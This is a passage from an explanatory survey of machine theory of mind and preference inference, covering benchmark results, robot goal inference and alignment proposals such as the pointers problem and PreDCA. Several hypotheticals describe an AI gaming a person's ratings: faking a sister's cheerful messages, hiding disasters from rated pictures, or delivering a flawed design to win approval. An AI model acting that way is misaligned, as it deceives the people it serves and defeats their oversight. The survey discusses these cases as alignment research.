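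The designers of these systems decided beforehand which mental states to consider. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, see this as a general weakness of explicit models, each of which describes one agent in one task. They propose a programming language with terms such as "knows" and "wants", which researchers can use to model any situation. *AutoToM* (2025) instead automates the modelling. Its system proposes which mental states matter for a question, runs the inference, and revises the model based on the result.

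### How newer models score on the same questions

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, compared these systems with newer language models and with their own system, PIP-ToM, which extends an existing inverse-planning model with a record of what each character saw, did and heard. PDDL-Mind translates the story into a formal list of states and checks that each action could have caused the next state, but it doesn't invert a planner.

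| System | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 55.7% | 32.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4, unaided | 98.0% | 49.7% | 85.5% |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-4o | 64.3% | 48.0% | 35.3% |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 50.7% | 76.6% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% | 81.4% |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 91.0% | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
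| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 94.6% |

Without an added method, GPT-5.4 closes the earlier gap between language models and people in inferring beliefs, so a method can add at most two points. On MuMA-ToM, GPT-5.4 alone scores higher than GPT-4o did with AutoToM or LIMP, so the newer model raised the score more than either method did.

On the two-choice questions about goals, however, GPT-5.4 got only half right, and PIP-ToM raised its score by more than 40 points. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this gap may have closed too. A model can also score 50% because it consistently makes the same mistake on some types of question. Without help, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B got 1.3% on questions like the one about Mary, so reversing its answers would have given nearly 99%. One sentence of instruction might fix such an error without inverse planning.

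PDDL-Mind's 85.7% on goals also suggests that much of the improvement comes from keeping an accurate record of events. It beat AutoToM by 16 points without using inverse planning, although it used only text. Liao and colleagues found some evidence that inverse planning also helps. On 300 questions about what one character thinks another wants, their full system scored 96.7%, while matching the same kind of evidence directly to the answers scored 76.0%. However, direct matching is a fairly weak baseline, and a strong language model might do better with the same record.

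Keeping a separate record for each character matters most when a character's world model is out of date. In another test, Liao and colleagues moved an object while a character wasn't looking. Without separate records, the system identified the object's real location every time, but correctly reported where the character thought it was only 22% of the time. With them, it correctly reported the character's belief 99% of the time. The version without separate records made the same mistake as an observer who knows that the corner café has reopened and assumes that the woman knows it too.

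### Networks trained on trajectories

A network can also learn to infer goals directly from recorded paths. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained one on simulated pedestrians who walk between 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Every place is open, but each pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. On each trip, the pedestrian picks a kind of activity, chooses a place for it that they believe is open, and takes a nearly direct route there.

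The network takes as input part of the current walk and some of the same pedestrian's earlier trips. One component estimates the pedestrian's preferences, and another estimates which places the pedestrian thinks are open. A third predicts the destination using only these two estimates and the current walk. During training, the simulator supplies the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations.

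Doering and colleagues compared it with explicit Bayesian inversion, which used a softmax model of walking and counts of the pedestrian's past visits to each place. Given half the walk, the network identified the right destination 36.3% of the time and explicit inversion 34.8%. For pedestrians who weren't in the training data, explicit inversion did better, at 40.4% to 36.1%. Given the whole walk, the network reached only 55.6% and explicit inversion 93.1%. The network averages over all the steps, which dilutes the last one. The explicit model assumes that people walk more or less straight to their destination, which is a large advantage because the simulated pedestrians do.

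The network was much worse at inferring beliefs. It was right about 76.1% of the places, but calling every place open would have scored at least 79%, because at most five of the 24 were believed closed. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it combines the share of false beliefs the network found with the share of its reports that were correct. The network's F1 score was 33%, compared with zero for always answering "open". Removing the belief part of the network changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one point.

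*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) infers other agents' goals and beliefs without needing labels for them. Its agent plans with a learned world model and has access to its own goal and beliefs. It trains two further networks to recover that goal and those beliefs from its own actions, and checks that the recovered versions would lead its policy to act the same way again. It then applies both networks to its teammates, assuming that they act for similar reasons.

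Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind in battles from the computer game StarCraft. On one of the harder maps, teams using MetaMind won 80% of the time after limited training, compared with 72% for MARIE, a system whose agents share information during training, and 46% for a system whose agents send each other messages. MARIE did slightly better on some of the easy maps. MetaMind's lead over MARIE was larger when the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run. After a little further training, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 63% over eight maps, compared with 26% for MARIE.

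These win rates show that the inferences help with teamwork, but a team can win more often even if the inferred goals are wrong. Because all the teammates want to win, MetaMind infers something closer to a tactic than a preference. Wang and colleagues prove that the method picks the right goal from a finite list if the mismatch between the observer's models and the other agent is small enough. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent who thinks very differently from the observer.

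### Robots that infer a task or a partner's goal

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* tests whether a robot can learn a task from one to three demonstrations by inferring the program behind them. The robot never hears the task described. It proceeds as follows:

1. A language model that also takes images proposes several short programs, each a possible statement of the task.
2. A planner checks whether the demonstration satisfies each program and generates other ways of doing the same task.
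3. A program scores well if the demonstrator's way was cheap compared with the alternatives, and if the program explains details that would otherwise be a coincidence.
4. The language model sees the scores and failures, proposes better programs, and the cycle repeats.

The coincidences in step 3 can be strong evidence. If only one in fifty low-effort ways of moving a mug to a coaster keeps it upright throughout, a demonstration that does so is about fifty times more likely under the goal "put it on the coaster and keep it upright" than under "put it on the coaster" alone.

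The main comparison used the same kind of language model to propose and refine programs without the planner's scores. In a two-dimensional world, the researchers tested whether the inferred program led to the right behaviour in new scenes:

| Tasks | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

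Extra demonstrations helped a great deal when a planner could check the proposals, but hardly at all otherwise. On a real robot arm, the full system found the right program for three of four tasks, while the version without the planner's scores found none. With three demonstrations, the full system's program gave the right behaviour in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. Four tasks is a small sample, but the large difference in both settings is good evidence that the planner adds something the language model lacked.

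A robot working with a person has to infer that person's goal during the task. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a flat picture of how it should look from their own side and could not see the other's. A language model predicted what the person would do for each of four pictures they might have, then compared these predictions with what the person had done and updated the robot's beliefs.

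Five graduate students took part. They and the robot needed an average of 5.2 steps with this inference and 6.4 without it, and everyone finished the structure both ways. The average questionnaire score for trust in the robot was 84.9 with the inference and 81.1 without. With five people, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The robot updated its beliefs only twice per task, but the average probability of the right picture rose each time.

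A robot trained by reinforcement learning did far worse, and four of the five students gave up on it. In simulation, two copies of the system had finished every structure in five steps, but one copy paired with a language model finished none. The system had probably learned to work with partners that behaved like itself, and the students behaved differently.

### Calibration and transparency

An inverse planner's explicit posterior might be a better guide to how sure the observer should be, even where a language model answers as accurately. An observer is *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. An assistant needs calibration to know when to ask before acting.

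Bayes' rule gives calibrated answers if the prior and the planner are correct. When a language model replaces the planner, small errors compound. The videos in MMToM-QA contain 36 actions on average. If the language model overstates the relative probability of each action under one goal by 5%, the odds are wrong by a factor of almost six by the end. Liao and colleagues say that PIP-ToM's scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, and Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibration to future work. Accuracy scores can't reveal the problem, because a correct answer counts the same whether the observer gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. NIPE comes closest to a test, but it shows that the model is unsure about the same stories as people are, not that its probabilities match how often it is right.

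The case for transparency is stronger. Someone who doubts NIPE's answer can read the code, find a wrong rule about keys and correct it. The programs in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* are also readable. A user of Doering and colleagues' network can change an estimated preference or belief and see how the predictions change. Replacing the estimated preferences halfway through a walk with a profile for a different activity raised the probability of places for that activity by an average of 34 percentage points. Marking the destination as closed reliably lowered its probability, but didn't consistently shift that probability to similar places that were open.

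Doering and colleagues argue that a language model has no separate estimate of a person's beliefs that a user can edit, though they concede that someone could build one around the model. A user can also tell the model that the woman thinks the café is closed and ask again, but other parts of the answer may change along with her belief. Even an estimate that users can read may be wrong. The pedestrian network displays the beliefs it infers, but it misses many false ones.

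### What the answer keys leave out

Many questions in MMToM-QA name a possible goal and ask what the person would then believe. The correct answer is the belief that makes the person's latest action sensible. If Elizabeth wants wine and is about to open the fridge, she probably thinks there is wine in it. The answer key is based on the assumption that people search efficiently, so a system that makes the same assumption will do well on these questions. For a harder test, Jin and colleagues had three people control the simulated person in two new apartments. They report that BIP-ALM still worked, although the three people were pursuing goals that the researchers had assigned.

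Most of the tests also supply the possible answers. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a key limitation of BIP-ALM and LIMP, which researchers had evaluated only on multiple-choice questions. Thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hard part, as the 24% score on tasks with conditions or counting suggests. The test that produced this score is the closest of these to open-ended, but all its tasks were about where to put objects.

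Wanting a cupcake rather than a wine glass is also a very simple preference. The people in these videos want one thing at a time, never give in to temptation and don't have to weigh one want against another. A similar question about a woman leaving her office could test whether a model can tell which of two cafés she is heading for, but not whether it can infer how many minutes she would walk for better coffee. An assistant would have to know that before suggesting a third café.

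## Arguments about preferences stated in the person's own world model

In the tests so far, agents wanted to reach a café, a trophy or a cupcake, and anyone watching could see whether they succeeded. Much of what people want is harder to check. Suppose the woman from the office has a sister in another city and wants her to be happy. She knows how her sister is doing only from messages and occasional visits. In her world model, her sister's happiness is a *latent variable*, which she never observes directly but which explains what she does observe. People also care about things they will never find out, such as whether a school friend who disappeared ten years ago is well.

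If a person's preferences are about variables in her own world model, an assistant with a better model has to work out what in the world those variables correspond to, if anything. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the *pointers problem*. The assistant repeats her mistakes if it plans with her model, but the things she cares about may not appear in its own.

### When the person's estimate is wrong

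The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes an obvious way round the problem, which is to restate preferences in terms of observations. If $U(x)$ is the utility of the true state of affairs $x$, and $d$ is everything the woman observes and does, then

$$U'(d) = E[U(x) \mid d]$$

is her own estimate of how well things are going. A woman who maximises the expected value of $U$ also maximises the expected value of $U'$, so none of her choices can show whether she wants a happy sister or evidence of one.

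The two come apart when someone else acts for her. Suppose a happy sister is worth 10 to her and an unhappy one nothing. She thinks her sister is 90% likely to be happy if her messages are cheerful and 30% likely if they are gloomy. In fact her sister is struggling and hides it. An assistant that knows this has two options:

| What the assistant does | The woman's estimate | Expected value of what she cares about |
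|---|---|---|
| Helps her sister write cheerful messages | 9 | 2 |
| Helps her sister find a doctor and stop pretending, with a 70% chance of success | 3 | 7 |

An assistant that maximises her estimate helps with the messages. Her estimate assumes that the messages reflect her sister's mood, and the assistant can make that assumption false without her knowing.

Asking the person to judge the results doesn't solve the problem. If an assistant shows her pictures of possible futures and learns from her rankings, it may learn to keep disasters out of the pictures without preventing them. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she would have to predict the results of each action, which is what she needed help with.

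A better remedy is to model what she believed when she gave her rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea for people who see only part of what an AI has done. In simplified notation, a person's rating after seeing $o$, and the true value of the full course of events $\xi$, are

$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_i w_i\, b_i(o), \qquad \text{value}(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(\xi)$$

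Here $w_i$ is how much the woman values feature $i$, $b_i(o)$ is the degree to which she believes it is present, and $f_i(\xi)$ is the degree to which it is actually present. If she rates a month of cheerful messages at 9, and the assistant knows she was 90% sure her sister was happy, it can infer a weight of 10 and apply that weight to her sister's real condition. If it wrongly assumes that she realised the messages were misleading and was only 20% sure her sister was happy, it infers a weight of 45.

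The method also needs the right list of features. A single feature called "goodness" could satisfy the definition, but we would have to know what the person values already to know how much goodness each course of events contains.

### When nothing in the better model matches

Suppose a man leaves food at his grandmother's grave every week to keep her ghost content, but the assistant's model contains no ghosts. The assistant then has no true value for the ghost's contentment to compare with the man's estimate.

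This may be harmless. He may want her to be content *if* she is there, in which case he already has an answer for a world without ghosts. Wentworth's difficulty is more serious if the man explains most of his morality, including why he is honest and works hard, by what his ancestors would feel. If he learned that there are no ghosts, he might decide to honour her memory, look after her living relatives or give up the whole system. An assistant might correctly predict which he would do first, but he might not trust that first reaction. His past behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because a man who likes the custom or wants his family's approval would leave the same food.

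A concept in the person's model may also only partly match the assistant's model. The woman may think of her sister's depression as one underlying condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems, such as poor sleep and low mood, that keep one another going. An assistant that models only the separate problems has no variable for "the depression" that she wants gone. It shouldn't aim to convince her that the depression has lifted, and it would waste its more detailed knowledge if it relied on her simpler model.

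One answer is that she can trust a model without sharing it. She would probably accept a good psychiatrist's judgement of her sister over her own, even if the psychiatrist described the illness differently. The assistant could use whichever model she would expect to best track what she cares about. This works well in the depression case but less well in the ghost case, because the man may have no idea who would be an expert on what he ought to do if there are no ghosts. It also makes the assistant's objective depend partly on her trust, so a persuasive assistant could gain by winning trust it hadn't earned.

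Sometimes a match is guaranteed. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different latent variables. Suppose they each predict two long series of tosses of a bent coin, and Alice's latent variable is the coin's bias. It meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once she knows the bias, one series tells her nothing more about the other.
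- *Redundancy:* either series alone tells her nearly everything about the bias that both together would.

Under these conditions, if Bob's latent variables also satisfy mediation, they must at least approximately determine the bias. Alice can have this guarantee only if her variable meets both conditions.

The sister's happiness probably doesn't qualify, since one message or one visit reveals only a little about it. The result also requires both agents to make the same predictions, but an assistant is useful partly because it can predict things the woman can't. The result makes it plausible that an AI would share concepts such as "tree" or "coin", which leave clear traces in many places, but it is less reassuring about the concepts that matter most to people.

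Designers have to make an AI act on what people mean by "happy", even if the common reply is right that a capable AI will understand this perfectly well. An AI trained to get a button pressed might know exactly what kind of power station an engineer has in mind and still hand over a design with a flaw that she won't notice until she has pressed the button.

### Whose beliefs the assistant should use

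Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned with a user if it maximises the user's expected utility *according to the user's own beliefs*. A user deciding which AI to switch on would choose this one, because she would expect it to serve her preferences best.

Kosoy argues that starting from the woman's beliefs need not commit the assistant to her mistakes, because it then learns more than she does. If the assistant reads a letter from the sister's doctor, it should conclude what the woman would conclude from the same letter. An AI that started from different beliefs might have her preferences exactly right and still make plans that she has good reason to reject.

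The answer works for people whose beliefs respond to evidence. If the man is completely certain that his grandmother's ghost exists, no letter will change his mind, and an assistant that starts from his beliefs will keep acting for the ghost's benefit. The assistant could instead start from the beliefs he would endorse on reflection, but it would then have to infer those too.

### Finding a person inside an AI's world model

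All these proposals take it for granted that the assistant knows whose preferences to infer. Kosoy's *PreDCA*, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", is an attempt to define even that mathematically. She has since renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains it in plain language. The AI would proceed as follows:

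1. Form hypotheses about the physical world and about what every computer program would output.
2. Work out which programs the physical world is running, in brains as well as in computers. Roughly, a program is running if the world would have looked different had its output been different. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, supply the mathematics for this step.
3. Find the programs that behave like agents, and infer a utility function for each.
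4. Pick out the AI's *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing.
5. Decide which precursor is the user.
6. Maximise the user's utility function, as inferred from the user before the AI existed.

The last step removes any incentive for the AI to change the user's preferences, since nothing it does can alter the past. It also means the AI pursues what she wanted when she switched it on. One requirement Soto lists for the proposal is that pursuing those earlier preferences must leave room for people's morals to develop.

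The inference in step 3 uses the formula

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_\pi\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi^*)\,\big]}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of following policy $\pi$, and $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. The denominator is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as the agent. A utility function scores highly if it is simple and the agent is unusually good at satisfying it.

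In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose the basket holds 20 items, eight of them red. Four items picked at random would all be red about one time in 69, and would be exactly those four in that order one time in 116,280. Wanting exactly those items in that order therefore fits her behaviour about 1,700 times better than wanting red things. But if that explanation takes 25 bits to write down and "red things" takes 10, its prior probability is about 33,000 times lower, so "red things" is about 20 times more probable overall.

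The formula can also rule out explanations that reverse a person's preferences. If Alice wanted to avoid red things, she would have made the worst possible choice, and every random policy would do at least as well. The formula can reject this explanation because it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that simplicity alone can't rule it out.

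### Whether the formula finds preferences

A utility function that rewards behaving exactly like the agent is harder to exclude. Suppose the woman makes 1,000 choices between two options, and a 300-bit program reproduces them all. The utility function "do whatever this program does" takes about 300 bits to specify, and only one random sequence of choices in $2^{1000}$ would match hers, so this utility function scores $2^{700}$. If "get good coffee" takes only 50 bits, but she makes some mistakes and one random sequence in $2^{600}$ gets coffee as good as hers, then it scores $2^{550}$. The first score is higher, so the inferred preference under the formula is that she wants to behave exactly as she does.

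The result depends as much on what "randomly chosen" means as on the preference for simple utility functions. If the random policies come from random programs, with shorter ones more likely, the chance of drawing a copy of her is about $2^{-300}$. That cancels the penalty for the length of her program, and the copy's score falls to about 1. "Get good coffee" then scores higher if fewer than one random program in $2^{50}$ would do as well as she does.

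Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two functions must be essentially the same in the neighbourhood of any given history. She acknowledges that the conjecture is false as stated. One counterexample changes the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes. She thinks other versions might be true.

She also describes a tension in the approach. The inference becomes exact only for an agent that already gets what it wants as well as possible, and nobody can improve on such an agent. For anyone else, errors in the inferred utility function could cancel out the benefit of better planning. She proposes giving the AI an advantage the person lacks, such as more computing power, but nobody has yet proved that the advantage outweighs the errors.

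Soto argues that PreDCA solves the pointers problem because a simple utility function will describe what the user values in the physical world and leave out her mistakes. This argument is reasonable for red fruit. But for the man at the grave, the utility function "keep the ghost content" is simple and refers to nothing real. "Put food on this stone every week" is also simple and refers to something real, but it leaves out why he does it.

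### Picking out the agent and the level of description

Many agents could have stopped the AI from existing. Soto mentions the user's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded. Kosoy suggests picking out the user by her causal interaction with the AI. If the AI starts up in a room with her, she reacts to its outputs and it observes her reactions almost at once. No other agent has such a tight feedback loop with it.

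However, the test for which programs are running may give false positives. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another looks for a proof that there is none. At most one can succeed, so imagining a different result for either changes the result of the other, and the test may report that both are running when only one is. Kosoy replies that a person produces many outputs, and that a computer running one such search carries no information about the rest of them. This makes it unlikely that the AI would mistake a search program for a person, but it doesn't show that the boundary the test gives for a person would match the one she would draw herself.

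It is also hard to decide whether to describe her as a single planner, a collection of competing habits and plans, or a network of cells. These descriptions may all predict her behaviour well and still imply different wants, or none. For example, the woman who buys a cake most evenings and regrets it could be described as one weak-willed agent, or as an evening self and a morning self who disagree.

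Kosoy starts with the simplest description, a single agent, and adds to it only if the theory fails. She compares human values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She adds that asking whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have values. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks values must be precisely defined before they can guide an AI. But counting a few more particles hardly moves the sun's centre of mass, whereas counting the evening self and not the morning self reverses the cake buyer's preferences.

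A simpler proposal from 2022 builds on PreDCA but leaves out most of the physics. It assumes an AI with a learned world model and a separate search for actions that score well on a utility function. A classifier picks out the human operator in the world model. The AI then applies nearly the same formula as PreDCA to its predictions of what the operator would do, including in situations that have never come up. The AI could use everything it has learned about people, from psychology to moral philosophy. The proposal's only test of the inference was a toy problem with short lists of possible policies, environments and utility functions.

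Most of the difficulty is now in the classifier. A trained network doesn't come with a list of the computations it represents, and nobody knows how to search it for one that corresponds to a person. If researchers could find that computation, they might be able to read the person's preferences from the same part of the network.

Separating the utility function from the world model can also stop the AI from asking questions. Suppose it is considering inviting the sister for a surprise visit. The visit has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the woman and a 40% chance of being worth −10, so inviting the sister has an expected value of 2. Asking the woman first is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, because the AI can drop the plan if she says no. But if it still values the visit at the current average of 2 whatever she answers, asking is worth only $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. This is less than 2, so it sends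 the invitation without asking. To avoid this, it has to treat the woman's answer as evidence about its own goal.

### Modelling people as they wish to be modelled

People could also choose the level of description at which they are modelled. Under this proposal, the AI could plan with its most accurate model of the world but infer people's preferences from a model of them that they would accept. The cake buyer would probably say that the purchases are lapses and that her regret shows what she wants. The AI would infer how she prefers to be modelled along with her other preferences, and revise its model of her accordingly.

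One objection is that this is circular, since the AI needs a model of her before it can infer how she wants to be modelled. If it starts by treating the cakes as lapses, it takes her regret seriously, infers that she wants it to discount lapses, and confirms its first model. If it starts by treating the cakes as what she really wants, it interprets her regret as politeness and confirms that model instead. The outcome therefore depends on which model it starts with. People may also prefer flattering descriptions to accurate ones. Someone who never gives anything away may still think of himself as generous, so his view of how he should be described may be unreliable.

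Nobody has turned this proposal into a procedure. A formal version would need a way to compare plans across models that divide up the world differently, which is the pointers problem again. Still, the idea explains why a description shouldn't be chosen by accuracy alone. A cell-by-cell model of the cake buyer might predict her best, but it would give an assistant no reason to take her side against the bakery.

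### Outcomes nobody has had a chance to choose between

Even a perfect interpretation of someone's choices reveals only their preferences in the situations they have faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. For example, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would much rather not have one there. The problem grows with an AI's abilities, because an AI that can bring about more outcomes needs to know how people would value more of them.

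His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, although he has never met this person, because almost everyone values their health. In general, if outcome $o$ affects outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its value is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(E[V(x_i) \mid o] - E[V(x_i) \mid \text{not } o]\Big)$$

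where $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. The expectations use the person's own beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and the injection −1, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth $-1 + (-4) - (-10) = 5$. An observer who sees only that she got vaccinated might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. That fits her behaviour, but it leads to the wrong prediction if someone invents a pill that prevents flu without an injection.

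De Font-Reaulx attributes the error to representing values by a single utility function, which can show that Miriam prefers vaccination but not why. This criticism applies to some uses of IRL more than others. He accepts that planners with a world model, which separate reward from long-run value, have the right tools. Deciding which outcomes have a reward of their own is harder. Miriam's behaviour alone can't determine that, for the same reason that the café walks couldn't separate a preference for the walk from a preference for the coffee.

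His argument is most convincing for disasters. Nobody has to observe how people react to an asteroid strike, because it would destroy nearly everything they are known to value. The argument is weaker for outcomes that separate things that have always occurred together. If a program could write messages exactly like the sister's after her death, some people would want them and others would be horrified. Few could say in advance which of their values would decide their reaction.

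The formula also makes it easy to correct someone's beliefs. Suppose a man's enjoyment of smoking is worth 5 to him, and serious illness is worth −100. He thinks smoking adds one percentage point to his risk of illness, so he values smoking at 4. If it really adds 20 points, the same calculation gives −15. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help him smoke, but leaves the question open. The correction is possible only because "illness" means the same in both models, and correcting a probability would not work for the man at the grave.

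### Preferences as a summary of values

Every proposal so far has tried to infer a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong target. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People construct these rankings from reasons, and the reasons use concepts such as honesty, health and beauty, which both describe and evaluate. For example, deciding whether an act is helpful means estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. An observer who knows only the rankings can't tell how the person would rank options in a new case.

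Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. She may have no preference between them, and a slightly higher income in either country may not give her one, as it would if she valued them equally. An observer who assumes softmax choice and sees similar people split evenly would infer that the two options have the same value, since a utility function can't represent two options as incomparable. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

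A reward for each state and action also cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the state includes every relevant past event, because whether an action keeps a promise may depend on what someone said last week.

They propose replacing the single utility function with a three-stage model of choice. People *evaluate* the options by each of their values separately, *commensurate* the results as far as they can, and then *decide*. An observer could in principle invert this process as it would invert a planner, but they doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest taking the meanings of the concepts from language models, which have learned how people use words such as "helpful".

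Their larger proposal is to change what AI systems aim at. An assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate, and other systems should follow the standards of their own roles. Even without a complete account of anyone's values, a good assistant would know not to write the sister's cheerful messages or take away the smoker's cigarettes.

Kosoy defends utility functions because a large body of successful theory rests on them. She thinks critics should offer either a demonstrably better alternative or a concrete problem that can't be solved without an alternative. The promise and the emigrant come close to being such problems, although a utility function over whole histories can handle the promise. The demand for a better alternative is harder to meet, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present a research programme and say they don't aim to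 argue decisively for any one of their theses.

Standards for roles don't make inverse planning unnecessary, since under these standards an assistant still has to estimate someone's goals in order to help. But they limit how much depends on that estimate. An assistant that misjudges how much the woman likes the farther café will suggest the wrong café, but it won't make sweeping changes to her life based on the mistake. The standards also contain words such as "harm" and "honest", so the pointers problem arises for them too.

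### Which of these questions an experiment could answer

The formula for $U'$ proves that nothing the woman does can show whether she cares about her sister or about the messages, but it doesn't show how often the difference matters. Researchers could measure this by hiding part of what an assistant did, asking people to rate the result, then revealing the rest and counting how many ratings change.

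Researchers could also test De Font-Reaulx's proposal by asking people about some of their values and beliefs, using his formula to predict how they would rate unfamiliar outcomes, and comparing the predictions with those of a language model given the same answers. To test the search for agents, they could place an agent with a known reward in a simulated world, train a network to predict that world, and check whether the method finds the agent and its reward inside the network. The idea of modelling people as they wish could fail a simple test, which is to start the process from two different descriptions of the same person and check whether it ends with the same description.

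No experiment could settle whether an assistant should buy the smoker his cigarettes, because people can disagree about that even when they agree on what he wants, what he believes and what smoking will do to him.
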